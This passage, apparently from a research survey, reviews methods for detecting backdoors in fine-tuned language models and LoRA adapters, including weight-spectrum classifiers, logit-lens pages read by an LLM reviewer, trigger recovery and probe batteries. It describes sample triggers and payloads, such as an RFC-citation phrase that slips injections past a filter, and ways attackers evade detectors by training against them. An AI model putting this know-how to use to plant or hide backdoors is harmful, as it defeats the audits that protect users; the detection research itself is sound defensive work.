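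To train and test the network, they built PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters with four kinds of backdoor. One is triggered by a rare word such as "cf" and another by a fixed sentence. The other two are triggered when the whole input is rewritten, either with a particular sentence structure or in biblical style. The payloads include mislabeling news articles and producing toxic replies.

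The classifier was at least 98% accurate, and usually 100%, in tests on Llama-2-7B with attacks that were also in its training data. Although its input is large, it was still 97% accurate when trained on only 100 adapters. A classifier trained at rank 256 was at least 96% accurate at eight other ranks, from 8 to 2,048.

Unfamiliar attacks were much harder to detect. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on one attack and tested it on each of the other three, which gives twelve combinations. In eleven of them, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The exception was the classifier trained on the attack that uses unusual sentence structure, which detected the biblical-style attack with 95% accuracy.

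In some of these failures, the classifier still ranked the adapters well, but the threshold learned from the old attack was in the wrong place for the new one. After training on inserted sentences, for example, it had an AUC of 0.965 on the biblical style but an accuracy of only 64%. Variety in the calibration set evidently matters a great deal, since training on three attacks at once, with a modified training method and an average of three classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

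### An independent comparison

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pisa later tested both approaches on attacks left out of training. Using PADBench adapters for Llama-2-7B that classify news articles, they trained each detector on three attacks and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each attack in turn. They also added their own detector, which keeps more detail than five statistics but far less than the raw weights. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads, which work in parallel. For each head, the detector computes 16 spectral statistics for the query matrix, 16 for the value matrix and 16 for the sum of the two.

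| Detector | Numbers per adapter | Mean AUC on the unfamiliar attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, first version | 5 | 0.47 | 1.5 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues | about 1.07 billion | 0.84 | 24 hours (the limit set) |
| Pitzalis and colleagues | about 49,000 | 0.94 | 31 minutes |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. This is a serious result for the five-number detector, but it does not show that the revised detector, which uses 20 numbers, would fail too. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the revised version, and half of its inputs would have been missing anyway because PADBench contains only query and value matrices. Layer 21, the team's choice for Llama-3.2-3B, may also be a poor choice for Llama-2-7B. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Sun and colleagues' classifier as well, which completed fewer than three full passes through its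 training data in 24 hours.

The Pisa detector also has weaknesses. Its average of 0.94 measures how reliably it scores backdoored adapters above clean ones. For its accuracy figures, the team set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a reviewer would not know. In a broader experiment, with training data covering several tasks, adapter ranks and adapter types, the AUC fell to 0.64 on one attack that was not in the training data, in which a single odd word makes the model produce toxic replies. The training data did include another backdoor that produced toxic replies, but it used a different kind of trigger.

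The type of adapter can affect a detector's accuracy as much as the attack does. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA ones, the AUC was 0.000, meaning every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. Pitzalis and colleagues saw a similar reversal, with an AUC of 0.26. The reversals probably occurred because AdaLoRA gives clean adapters a different spectrum, so what is abnormal in one type is normal in the other. Both detectors separated backdoored from clean AdaLoRA adapters perfectly once their training data included some AdaLoRA adapters. A score therefore means little unless the calibration set included adapters of a similar type and rank, which an adapter's configuration file normally states.

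### Attackers who know the detector

Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor the Pisa team tested against an attacker who tries to make a backdoored adapter's statistics look normal. Both call this an open problem. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that spreading a backdoor over more directions would weaken it, but did not measure how much.

Sun and colleagues did run such tests on their classifier. Adapters with random noise added to their weights never passed as clean, even when the noise was strong enough to damage them. An attacker who could train a copy of the classifier did much better. Sun and colleagues concluded that an attacker must give up a lot to evade detection, because the adapters that escaped most reliably also lost much of their backdoor. But in one of their settings, 65% of the altered adapters passed as clean, ordinary accuracy stayed at 97.1%, and the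 trigger still worked 79% of the time on average. A malicious publisher can make many attempts and upload only one that works. PADBench is public, so an attacker can train a copy of the classifier without inside access.

A reviewer can make this harder by keeping the calibration set and the trained detector private. The set should match the suspect adapter's base model, type, rank and choice of layers, and it should contain several attacks with different triggers and payloads. The team can estimate error rates more realistically by leaving one attack out of training and testing the detector on it, at the threshold they will actually use, than by testing on new examples of the attacks used in training. Even then, a low score is weak evidence that an adapter is clean. A high score is a reason to examine the adapter further, and its singular directions are a good place to start.

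## Reading a weight change as a list of words

The singular directions of a weight difference are long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret directly. A reviewer can translate them into words because every language model contains a matrix that links directions to tokens. This requires neither a trigger nor a collection of backdoored models, and the reviewer doesn't have to run the suspect model on any text. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

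### The logit lens

Before a language model writes a token, it normalises its final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised activation, so a token scores high when the two point in nearly the same direction. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this last step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

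$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows what the model would write if the remaining layers changed nothing.

The same calculation works for any vector of the right length, including the output directions u_i from the singular value decomposition of a weight difference. If the matrix writes into the activations, multiplying W_U by u_i scores every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the words most closely linked to the change.

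Scores from different directions are easier to compare as standard scores, which measure how many standard deviations a token is from the average. If the scores for one direction average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a token "invalid" that scores 0.39 has a standard score of 7.8. In a vocabulary as large as Gemma's, even a random direction gives some token a standard score of about 4.7, so only scores well above that, such as 7.8, are remarkable. The sign is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves the weight difference unchanged. A high score therefore shows that the fine-tune changed how the model writes a word, but not whether it made the word more or less likely.

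The lens is less reliable in early layers. It assumes that a layer stores a concept along the same direction the model uses for it at the output, but the layers in between can rotate and mix the information. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a correction called the J-lens. It estimates how a small change at a given layer shifts the final activation, averaged over a trusted model's runs on ordinary text. This gives one matrix J per layer, and the lens scores Jh instead of h. The logit lens is the special case where J leaves h unchanged. A refined version of the J-lens improved the paper's readings of weight differences in a model with 4 billion parameters.

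### A one-page summary of an update

Bulut used the logit lens to build a review method for teams that commission model updates from a supplier. A script compares the update with the base model and writes one page with two 40-row tables. A language model then reads the page together with the team's brief.

The directions table covers every layer. For each matrix that writes into the activations, the script takes the 16 strongest singular directions of the weight difference, along with the 32 MLP neurons whose output weights changed most. This gives 2,304 directions in Gemma 3 270M. The script looks up the ten best-matching tokens for each direction and lists the 40 most notable tokens overall, giving less weight to tokens that are common in ordinary answers or that also appear in clean fine-tunes. In three models from the development stage, these directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of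 the squared size of the change in a typical layer's MLP output matrix.

The answer-token table covers one whole component, the MLP in the last layer. No other layer follows it, so the logit lens can read its output without accounting for later changes. The script takes the 115 distinct tokens in the reference answers to six example tasks and feeds each token's vector to this MLP, once with the base model's weights and once with the updated weights. It subtracts the base output from the updated output, scores the difference against the vocabulary and lists the five tokens that the update raises most. The sign matters here, because a positive score means that the MLP now promotes that token more strongly.

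Three rows from the page of a backdoored update look like this, with the three most raised tokens in each:

| Answer token | Tokens the update raises most | Clean fine-tunes that raise the same top token |
|---|---|---|
| "test" | "invalid" 9.0, " invalid" 6.8, " Invalid" 6.6 | 0 of 22 |
| "Session" | " invalid" 5.3, " corresponding" 5.2, " return" 4.6 | 0 of 22 |
| "," | " <=" 5.5, "<=" 5.1, "++)" 5.1 | 0 of 22 |

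The row for "test" reveals the backdoor. Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens and to write them, so an activation that resembles the vector for "test" occurs where the model has just read that word or is about to write it. A reader who knows that every host name in the example tasks ends in "test" can infer that the update sometimes turns billing.northwind.test into billing.northwind.invalid. The row does not show when this happens, because the script never combines tokens into a prompt that could contain the trigger.

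The "test" row is suspicious because it shows one host name ending replacing another. The numbers alone would not have been enough to detect the backdoor. The page also gives each row's distance from the 22 clean fine-tunes, which is 9.9 for the "test" row. When Bulut compared clean fine-tunes with one another in the same way, their most unusual rows had values between 5.8 and 14.2, so 9.9 is not unusual.

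The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without tools or access to the weights. Its prompt included a warning that most rows are noise and an instruction not to guess a trigger. It returned up to three findings and a probability, from 0 to 100, that the update did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover. A probability above 50 counted as a flag. For the page above, the reviewer returned the finding that .invalid replaced .test in the host, with a probability of 93. With a brief that allowed this redirect, it returned the same finding, marked as covered, with a probability of 5.

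### What the reviewer found and missed

Bulut fine-tuned the 270-million-parameter model 1,520 times and checked that each update had learned its intended behaviour before reviewing it. The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of the 320 clean ones, which puts the true false positive rate below 4.1% with 95% confidence. In most of these false alarms, it reported a nonexistent replacement in a host name or path, often with an unrelated word such as "root" or "list".

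Two controls suggest that the reviewer used the evidence rather than suspecting every update. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. It flagged 1 when the brief allowed the redirect and 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to a different domain.

The detection rate fell as poisoned examples became rarer. The reviewer flagged 15 of 16 updates when poisoned examples made up 22% of the training data, 14 of 15 at 11% and 11 of 16 at 4%. Six of the seven missed pages listed "invalid", but most had only one or two rows of evidence. Bulut did not test shares below 4%. An attacker could lower the share further by adding clean data, which Souly and colleagues found barely weakens a backdoor.

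Results were also much worse for payloads unlike the one that guided the page's design.

| Planted change | Backdoored updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost, which played no part in the design | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a telemetry host | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the host name | 0 of 12 |
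| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

The method seems to work when a backdoor replaces a whole token at one of the positions the page examines. Even then, the reviewer had help from the brief, which stated that the update should not change where requests go, and from the prompt, which named a request's destination as a security matter. A team that worried about the wrong threat would write a less useful brief.

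### Whether the language model adds anything

Most of the backdoors can be detected from the page without a language model. Bulut wrote a short script that looks for a new word raised at a token that belongs to a host name or path. It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, the same number as GPT-6 Astra, but it also flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, while GPT-6 Astra flagged 7. Across all the planned comparisons, which included different briefs and extra kinds of clean update, the language model averaged 92.8% correct and the script 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

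Liu and Yang (2026) came to a similar view in *Computation, not weight access*, after they had language models audit small networks that make clinical predictions. They write that a few lines of code do as well as a language model once a person knows what kind of problem to look for. The language model's advantage was that it could design the search itself and explain the result in plain language. It also reported the networks' own noise as faithfully as the relationships the researchers had planted.

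The choice of language model matters too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon flagged 42 of the 47 backdoored updates and 1 of 80 clean ones, much like GPT-6 Astra, but an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that Bulut ran on his own computer flagged nothing. A malicious supplier might also be able to influence the verdict, because the supplier controls the weights and the weights determine the words that the language model reads. Bulut did not test this risk.

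### A cheap comparison of outputs

The same reviewer did better with a page from a test that does run the suspect update. In this output comparison, the base model and the updated model each process the six example tasks with their reference answers, without generating any text. A script then searches every answer position for tokens to which the updated model gives at least double the base model's probability. It keeps those that recur at the same answer token in three or more tasks. The test takes six passes through each model.

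This works even though none of the tasks contains the trigger, because the backdoor still has a small effect when the trigger is absent. Suppose the update raises the probability of "invalid" at the end of a host name from 0.0001 in the base model to 0.001. The word will almost never appear in generated code, but its probability has risen tenfold. The pair "test" and "invalid" was in the first row on 45 of the 47 comparison pages.

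| | Weight page | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes flagged | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters flagged | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference in detection could be chance for full fine-tunes (p = 0.07), but it is far too large to be chance for adapters. A team that can run the suspect safely should therefore not rely on the weight page alone. But the output comparison depends on the leak, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker can train such leaks away, though a trace remains in the weights.

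The method failed completely on adapters because Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, which left the last MLP unchanged and the answer-token table empty. The directions table listed some form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of those. Other adapters may well be readable, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found "HACK" words in heavily poisoned ones. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* presents a two-stage scanner that, as Bulut describes it, reads an adapter's directions as words and then searches for a trigger in the models it flags.

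Bulut also repeated a small part of the experiment on Gemma 3 1B, which has a billion parameters. The reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored full fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. The row for "test" stood out about twice as much as in the smaller model and came first in the answer-token table every time. This is encouraging, because one might expect the signal to fade in a larger model. The evidence was so clear that a simple threshold on the table's first row gave the right answer in all 81 reviews, while the language model made three mistakes. The script that looks for new host words wrongly flagged 17 of the 27 clean updates at the threshold Bulut had chosen for the smaller model. With only 36 updates, none of these rates is precise.

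### Looking for the trigger instead

Bulut's page can reveal a payload but not its trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the matrices that read from activations rather than those that write to them. If a fine-tune trained the model to respond to a certain word, the changes to these matrices should affect that word unusually strongly.

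In Khilar's example, a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that the answer might be Quito. The model correctly answers Lima, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever the user suggested. The tokenizer splits this trigger into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":".

For each token k and layer l, Khilar computes a raw score

$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average over matrices of } \lVert D\,x_l(k) \rVert,$$

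where D is the difference between the suspect's matrix and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune, and x_l(k) is the vector that the matrix would receive for token k. The score is the length of the product, so it is large when the change in the matrix acts strongly on that token. Khilar obtains x_l(k) by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". This takes less than fifteen minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the results can serve for every later suspect with the same base. The suspect itself never runs.

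#### Why raw scores fail

Ranking tokens by the raw score is nearly useless. Khilar scored the whole vocabulary in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions, so tokens that lie along those directions get high scores whatever the training data contained.

The remedy is to ask whether a score is high for this particular fine-tune. Khilar compares clean fine-tunes with one another to find each token's usual score μ(k) and standard deviation s(k), then computes

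$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

A made-up example shows the effect:

| Token | Raw score in the suspect | Average in clean fine-tunes | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "answer" | 40 | 39 | 2 | 0.5 |
| " ledger" | 14 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 |

The word "answer" has by far the highest raw score, but it scores about as high in every clean fine-tune, whereas " ledger" is six standard deviations above its usual value. Khilar tried both raw and standardised scores on three backdoored models. The standardised score identified the trigger in all three, and the raw score in none. Six clean fine-tunes are enough to standardise the scores, with one as the reference and five to measure normal variation, and they can come from a different task.

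The method scans the early layers, keeps each token's highest z, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns a single token. For the "Quartz ledger" model, it returned " ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. It found one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which each have roughly 360 million parameters. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before creating these triggers.

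#### A word the model noticed

A correct token is a good lead, but it does not prove that a backdoor exists. Khilar's training data also contained harmless phrases that shared words with the trigger, and the model answered honestly after them. For example, " ledger" appeared in the trigger and in the harmless phrases "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". The method found all six triggers in an earlier set when it used ordinary clean models as the reference. With what Khilar calls a prefix-aware reference, it found four and twice returned a word from a harmless phrase.

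Petrowitsch and colleagues tested for this problem with a related method. They trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. A company that fine-tunes a model on prompts beginning with a project name could easily produce the same signal. So the reviewer still has to run the suspect model in isolation, with and without phrases that contain the high-ranking word, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

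The evidence is also narrow. Khilar used one artificial task and one payload, put the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples and kept the token vectors fixed during fine-tuning. The main results come from models with half a billion parameters or fewer. In an early trial on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raw scores ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not test standardised scores at that size.

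#### An attacker who knows the score

Some attackers can avoid the method without knowing exactly what it computes. When Khilar kept the earliest layers unchanged during training, the method still found 12 of 14 triggers, because later layers that it scans still contained the signal. It found none of 16 when the backdoor was outside the scanned layers and those layers contained other changes. Scanning more layers did not help, because noise from uninformative layers obscured the signal.

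An attacker can evade detection even more effectively by training against the score itself. Khilar added the score to the training objective as a penalty, for two triggers at four strengths, and the method recovered neither trigger at any strength. The backdoor worked as well as before, with an attack success rate of 1.00, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 0.88. A negative result is therefore not a sign of safety when the supplier might be malicious.

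In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere and ranked first overall. Reporting the top token from each place would have included the trigger every time, but it would also give the reviewer about ten words to check for every suspect. Nobody has measured how often such a list would raise false alarms on clean models.

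### A readable trace need not be the mechanism

A team may be unable to remove a backdoor by restoring the weights that reveal its trigger to their original values, because other weights can keep the backdoor working. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97.

The likely explanation is that fine-tuning changes many layers at once, and several of them can learn to recognise the same phrase. Khilar found that no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor. Disabling it required restoring the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. The scan reads only some of the matrices in a few early layers, so the remaining changes can keep the backdoor working.

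Conversely, one of Khilar's models lost its backdoor completely during later training, but the method still ranked its trigger word first because the weights retained traces of what the model had learned to detect. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a strong reading whether a backdoor works, and a team can't repair a model by erasing the reading.

A simpler use of the recovered word is to filter it out of every prompt. In six models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The filter protects only the systems that apply it, and it works only if the right word was found.

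### Language models as auditors of whole checkpoints

Zeng and colleagues tested a different kind of audit on larger models. They gave two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a complete checkpoint (the full set of a model's weights) and let them decide how to examine it. The auditors could analyse the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but they had no base model for comparison and no information about the trigger or payload. Each had to label the checkpoint tampered, clean or undetermined.

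The test included 103 unedited public models and 114 backdoored ones, all variants of three base models with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters.

| Auditor | Backdoored models called tampered | Clean models called tampered | Backdoored models called clean | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (73%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) | 0 of 114 | 0 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | 47 of 114 | 96 of 103 |

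GPT-6 Astra never called any model clean, and it gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models. The lack of a verdict was still evidence that a model was clean, because clean models were 3.6 times as likely as backdoored ones to get no verdict. A "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 was weaker evidence, since clean models were only 2.3 times as likely as backdoored ones to receive it.

These rates are far better than the 2 of 17 in Bulut's earlier trial with single models, but the two tasks are very different. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few neurons in the last layer, and the weights of these neurons are often unusually large or small compared with their neighbours, which an auditor can notice without a base model. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes across many weights, which are probably harder to spot without a base model. Zeng's auditors could also run the suspect model.

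An earlier trial by Zeng and colleagues shows that an audit can easily look more impressive than it is. Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model and recovered part of the payload, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. In a separate session with the same instructions, Claude mistook a normal activation pattern in the unedited model for tampering.

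## Testing outputs without knowing the trigger

The most direct way to find a backdoor is to run the suspect model, in isolation, and look for the payload. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it, and the number of possible triggers grows very quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, different three-token phrases. Suppose a team can run 10,000 short prompts a second and tries each phrase only once:

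| Trigger length | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 5 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 2.9 days |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | 396 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 20 million years |

A thousand such machines could test every three-token phrase in about five months, but testing every four-token phrase would still take too long. Exhaustive search is therefore practical only for the shortest triggers.

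A tester may not need the exact trigger to detect a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test that tries 62,599 candidate triggers and records how much probability a model gives to the correct label. Backdoored and clean models produced visibly different results even when the real trigger was not among the candidates. The differences were noisy and varied from task to task, which makes it hard to build one detector for all tasks.

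### How a backdoor spreads to similar phrases

Lelle got useful results from a much shorter list of phrases. He tested LoRA adapters that turn the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model into a prompt injection filter, which labels each message INJECTION or BENIGN. In the poisoned examples, an injection began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labeled BENIGN. (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) Anyone who knew the phrase could get a malicious message past the filter.

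Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones was enough to make the adapter let through all 60 test injections that began with the trigger. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning. With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger almost never worked. Between those numbers, the result depended partly on the random seed, which determined, among other things, which injections Lelle poisoned. Adapters with 22 poisoned examples let through 69% of triggered injections on average, but the rate varied widely between seeds.

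The backdoor also responded to phrases that were not in the training data. In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered it 96% of the time, and RFC citations without a section number triggered it 90% of the time. Citations of other technical documents in the same form, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", triggered it only 17% of the time. The adapter had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" and a number. A tester will therefore find this backdoor by trying any RFC citation, but may see only a weak effect if they try only other kinds of technical reference.

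### Two statistics from a list of probes

Lelle's detector uses a probe battery, which is a fixed list of phrases that might resemble a trigger. The tester puts each phrase in front of every test injection and records r_p, the share of injections that the adapter now labels BENIGN. For m probes, the two statistics are

$$\text{mean attack rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} r_p, \qquad \text{outlier gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} r_p.$$

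Here is an invented example with five probes and three adapters:

| Probe | Clean adapter | Narrow backdoor | Broad backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "see RFC 2119" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| "per ISO 27001" | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| "section 4.2" | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| "approved by legal" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| "violet harbour nine" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| **Mean attack rate** | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
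| **Outlier gap** | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The outlier gap is large when one probe works much better than the rest, so it is less useful for detecting a backdoor that nearly any probe can trigger. If all five probes worked 90% of the time, the gap would be zero even though the mean attack rate would be 0.90.

Lelle tested the detector on four clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones, each trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The full battery had 21 probes, including the trigger and five other RFC citations. The detection rates below use the lowest threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters.

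| Battery | AUC, outlier gap | AUC, mean attack rate | Detected by gap | Detected by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 probes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the trigger made no difference, because the other RFC citations set off the same backdoor. With those citations also removed, the detector missed only adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, in which the trigger worked between 31% and 56% of the time on average. These backdoors are weak, but a filter is still poor if an attacker can get past it one time in three.

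The false positive rate is much less certain. Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to clear four clean adapters, so none of those four could be a false positive. A fifth clean adapter made the same way would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all of them. Later in the study, a clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, although the battery then had 45 probes, which makes a chance result more likely. With 60 test injections, two chance errors on a single probe are enough to exceed that threshold. Lelle expects the thresholds to rise as more clean adapters become available.

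The test takes little compute, since trying 21 probes on each of 60 injections requires only 1,260 short runs. But the tester has to know what a wrong answer looks like. That is easy for a filter with two labels, but for a general assistant the tester must decide in advance which behaviour would count as a payload.

### Other models and a second trigger

The outlier-gap threshold from the small model also worked on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The one clean adapter that Lelle probed had a gap of 0.016, and the six backdoored ones had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85. The larger model was easier to backdoor. With 15 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 96%, compared with 31% on the small model.

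The threshold also correctly classified all four adapters that Lelle probed on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but these adapters had learned to respond to a different part of the trigger, the lowercase token "per" at the start of the message, instead of "RFC". In the two adapters with strong backdoors, the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a control that should do nothing, activated the backdoor at least 85% of the time, apparently because the tokenizer splits off the same first token. So even a tester who guessed the full trigger could not predict which similar phrases would work on a given base model.

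The method's main weakness is that it can miss a backdoor when the test battery contains neither the trigger nor a close variant. Lelle trained three more adapters on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a second trigger, the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X". It worked 79% of the time on average. Close variants also worked, such as the same phrase with "A7Z" at the end, but nothing else in the battery did. Without the phrase and its variants, the three backdoored adapters had outlier gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, which did not distinguish them from a clean adapter with a gap of 0.029.

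The mean attack rate did slightly better. It was 0.004 for the clean adapter and 0.014, 0.008 and 0.019 for the backdoored ones, so the earlier threshold of 0.008 would clearly flag two of the three. Lelle suggests that "RFC" is rare enough to serve as a trigger by itself, whereas with a phrase made of common words, the model has to learn several of them together. If that is right, an attacker can make probing much harder by choosing an ordinary-sounding phrase.

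### A weight statistic that failed on a larger model

Lelle hoped that the weights could make up for gaps in the battery. The adapters change 196 matrices. For each one, Lelle computed the size of the change, adjusted for the size of the matrix:

$$n_j = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_j \rVert_F}{\sqrt{\text{rows}_j \times \text{columns}_j}}.$$

The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 numbers, which is high when some matrices change much more than others. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it perfectly separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones, including those that either probe statistic had missed. However, the lowest score of a backdoored adapter was only about 1% above the highest clean score.

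On the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell to 0.65. Poisoning had raised the statistic by about four times its normal variation among clean adapters on the small model, but by only a quarter of that variation on the large one, where the random seed affected it more than the backdoor did. Training more clean adapters would not solve this, because the statistic's values for clean and poisoned adapters overlap.

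Even on a single base model, the threshold depends on the adapter's rank. Lelle applied the threshold for rank 16 to three clean and three backdoored adapters at each of two other ranks. It flagged none of the six at rank 8 and all six at rank 32. On Llama, where there are 112 norms instead of 196, their standard deviation was nearly useless (AUC 0.56), but their average separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones.

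Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to concentrate the weight change in a few directions. In these results, several measures of concentration did little better than chance, and Lelle rejects the idea. That rejection seems too strong, because spectral entropy in the MLP matrices was lower in the backdoored adapters (AUC 0.92), which indicates more concentration.

The location of the backdoor may matter more. In one adapter, Lelle replaced the output of the last MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 with the output from a clean adapter, and the attack success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of the attention value matrix instead, in any group of four layers, left the rate at 47% or higher. A detector that checks only attention matrices could miss much of the evidence in an adapter like this one.

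### Letting the model write the next prompt

A fixed battery contains only phrases the tester thought of. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) use the suspect model to generate the prompts instead. Their method, self-feeding, starts with an ordinary prompt and sends each reply back as the next prompt, in a new conversation with no memory of the earlier ones. They hope the text will drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger. The tester needs only the model's text output, not its weights, its probabilities or a base model.

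They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on backdoors from eleven attack categories, such as data theft and surveillance. A typical trigger was "steal customer data", and the payload was a label naming the attack. They then started chains of up to ten steps from each of twenty prompts, including "Hello" and "How do I make coffee?". For comparison, they sent each prompt ten times unchanged.

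| Model | Parameters | Backdoor found by self-feeding | Backdoor found by repetition | False alarms from self-feeding on the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 of 20 prompts | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
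| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Self-feeding found a backdoor in five of the six models, and repetition found a backdoor in one. The only prompt that worked with repetition, "I lost my credentials can you help", was already close to the triggers for data theft.

Most chains find nothing, but a tester needs only one success per model. If each chain has a 5% chance of finding the backdoor and the chains are independent, twenty chains have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding it at least once. False alarms add up in the same way. Two of the 120 chains on clean models (1.7%) raised a false alarm, and at that rate twenty chains would wrongly flag about 29% of clean models. Hasan and Hossain emphasise the false-alarm rate per step, which is only 0.17%, but the method flagged one clean model in six, and that figure matters more to a team that has to accept or reject a whole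 model.

Both false alarms came from a keyword check. Clean Llama-3.2 mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition in one chain and wrote a science-fiction story about surveillance in the other. The only detection on the backdoored Llama was also in the surveillance category, in a chain that began with "What is AI?". It may be another false alarm. If so, self-feeding found four backdoors, not five.

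Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, with 60% fewer queries. But Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off in the same results, so it needs a test on new models.

#### Why the chains reached a trigger

The chains shifted abruptly from coffee to stolen passwords. On Mistral, several shrank to short offers of help, and then the model wrote a request of its own, such as one for database credentials. When the next step fed that request back to the model, the payload appeared. Hasan and Hossain's explanation is that a reply fed back as a prompt takes the place of the user's message, which leads the model to write what a user would write next. In their training data, 80% of the user messages were triggers.

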